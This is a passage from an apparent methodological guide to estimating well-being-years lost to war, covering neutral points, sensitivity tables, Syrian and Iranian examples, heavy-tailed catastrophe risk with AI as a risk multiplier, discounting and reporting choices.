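Suppose a war lowers life satisfaction by one point for 50 million people for three years. The loss to the living is 50 million × 1 × 3, or 150 million well-being-years.

Suppose the war also kills 100,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years at a satisfaction of 5.5. To value those years, the modeller needs a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If the neutral point is zero, each death removes 40 × 5.5, or 220 well-being-years, for a total loss of 22 million. If it is 2, each year counts as 3.5 and the total loss is 14 million.

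The next table changes one assumption at a time, in millions of well-being-years:

| Assumption | Loss to the living | Loss from deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, neutral point of 0 | 150 | 22 | 172 |
| Neutral point of 2 | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| Satisfaction falls by 0.4 instead of 1 | 60 | 22 | 82 |
| After the war, the loss fades by 20% a year | 350 | 22 | 372 |
| 500,000 deaths | 150 | 110 | 260 |
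| Each year counts 2% less than the one before | 147 | 15 | 162 |

The total depends most on the speed of recovery, which is also one of the least certain assumptions. The choice of neutral point changes the total by only 5%, because the war kills 0.2% of the population but makes everyone less satisfied. With a neutral point of zero, the war would have to kill about 680,000 people, or 1.4% of the population, for deaths to reduce total well-being as much as lost satisfaction does.

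By 2020, Syria's war had killed at least 400,000 people out of a pre-war population of 22 million. The living lost roughly 130 million well-being-years between 2011 and 2015, assuming that life satisfaction would otherwise have stayed at its 2010 level and that refugees lost as much as those who stayed. If each victim had 40 years left to live, the deaths caused a further loss of 70 million well-being-years with a neutral point of zero, or about 40 million with a neutral point of 2. The death toll covers a longer period than the surveys, so these figures overstate the share of the loss due to deaths.

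Deaths can also account for most of the well-being lost to unrest. At 220 well-being-years per death, the killing of 12,000 to 20,000 people in Iran's crackdown caused a loss of 2.6 to 4.4 million well-being-years. By Le and Tran's estimate, a month of tenfold unrest in a country of 90 million people causes a loss of only 0.4 million.

In very unhappy countries, the formula can count a death as a gain in well-being. Afghanistan's average is 1.45, so with a neutral point of 2, the death of a typical Afghan would count as a gain of 22 well-being-years. Even with a neutral point of zero, the formula values a Finnish life at more than five times an Afghan one. A modeller can avoid both problems by valuing every lost year at the same level, such as the world average, and should report the number of deaths separately either way.

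### Why the average and the median disagree

War sizes are heavy-tailed, so a few simulations can contain most of the deaths. Suppose that every run of a thirty-year simulation loses 1 billion well-being-years to ordinary conflicts, and that 5% of runs also contain a catastrophic war that kills 100 million people. At 220 well-being-years per death, the catastrophe costs 22 billion. Now suppose that AI doubles its probability to 10%:

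| Result | Without AI's effect | With AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Mean loss | 2.1 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Chance of a catastrophic war | 5% | 10% |

AI raises the mean loss by half without changing the median, because most runs still contain no catastrophe. The average of the worst 5% doesn't change either, because all of those runs were already catastrophic, but the average of the worst 10% rises from 12 billion to 23 billion. A modeller who reports only one measure of the tail can therefore miss the risk that the model was meant to study.

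The mean is also hard to estimate by simulation. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance in each run, 37% of batches of 1,000 runs will contain none, and a batch with two will imply twice the true risk. A more reliable method is to simulate runs with and without a catastrophe separately, then weight each average by the probability of that case.

Deaths account for more of the loss in the largest wars than in ordinary ones because survivors' life satisfaction can't fall below zero. A person at 5.5 can lose at most 5.5 points a year, and even in Afghanistan life satisfaction fell by only about half that. For 100 million deaths, changing the neutral point would reduce the loss from 22 billion to 14 billion, though it hardly affected the earlier example. No survey has measured life satisfaction after a war on that scale, so any estimate of the survivors' loss would be a guess.

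### Future generations and discounting

Discounting gives less weight to well-being in later years. At 2% a year, a well-being-year lost 24 years from now counts for about 62% of one lost today. A rate of zero is a sensible main case, with 2% as a sensitivity test. Economists often discount future income partly because they expect people to be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That reason doesn't apply to a point of life satisfaction, which already measures how well someone's life is going. Another reason to discount is that a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to benefit, but a model that simulates catastrophes already includes that possibility, so discounting for it would count it twice.

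Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people are never born. The answer makes little difference to the estimated loss from most wars, but a large difference for a war that could end humanity. If 8 billion people each lost 40 years at a satisfaction of 5.5, the loss would be about 1.8 trillion well-being-years. If humanity would otherwise have continued at the same size and satisfaction for 1,000 years, counting everyone who would have lived raises the loss to 44 trillion, 25 times as much. The modeller should report the loss to future generations separately from the loss to people already alive, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on this choice.

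### What to report

For each scenario, the modeller should give the median loss, the mean loss, the probability of a catastrophe and the average loss if one occurs. The median describes a typical future, while the mean also reflects rare disasters. The threshold for a catastrophe should be a fixed number of deaths, such as 10 million, so that it means the same thing in every scenario.

Running the model with and without its conflict module, which generates wars and unrest, shows how much the outcome depends on that module. The modeller needs three versions: one with no conflict, one with the baseline hazards, and one with AI's multipliers applied to those hazards. The difference between the first two is the loss of well-being from conflict in general, and the difference between the last two is AI's effect on well-being through conflict. All three should use the same assumptions about AI's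 effect on peacetime growth. Otherwise, gains from faster growth could mask losses from increased conflict.
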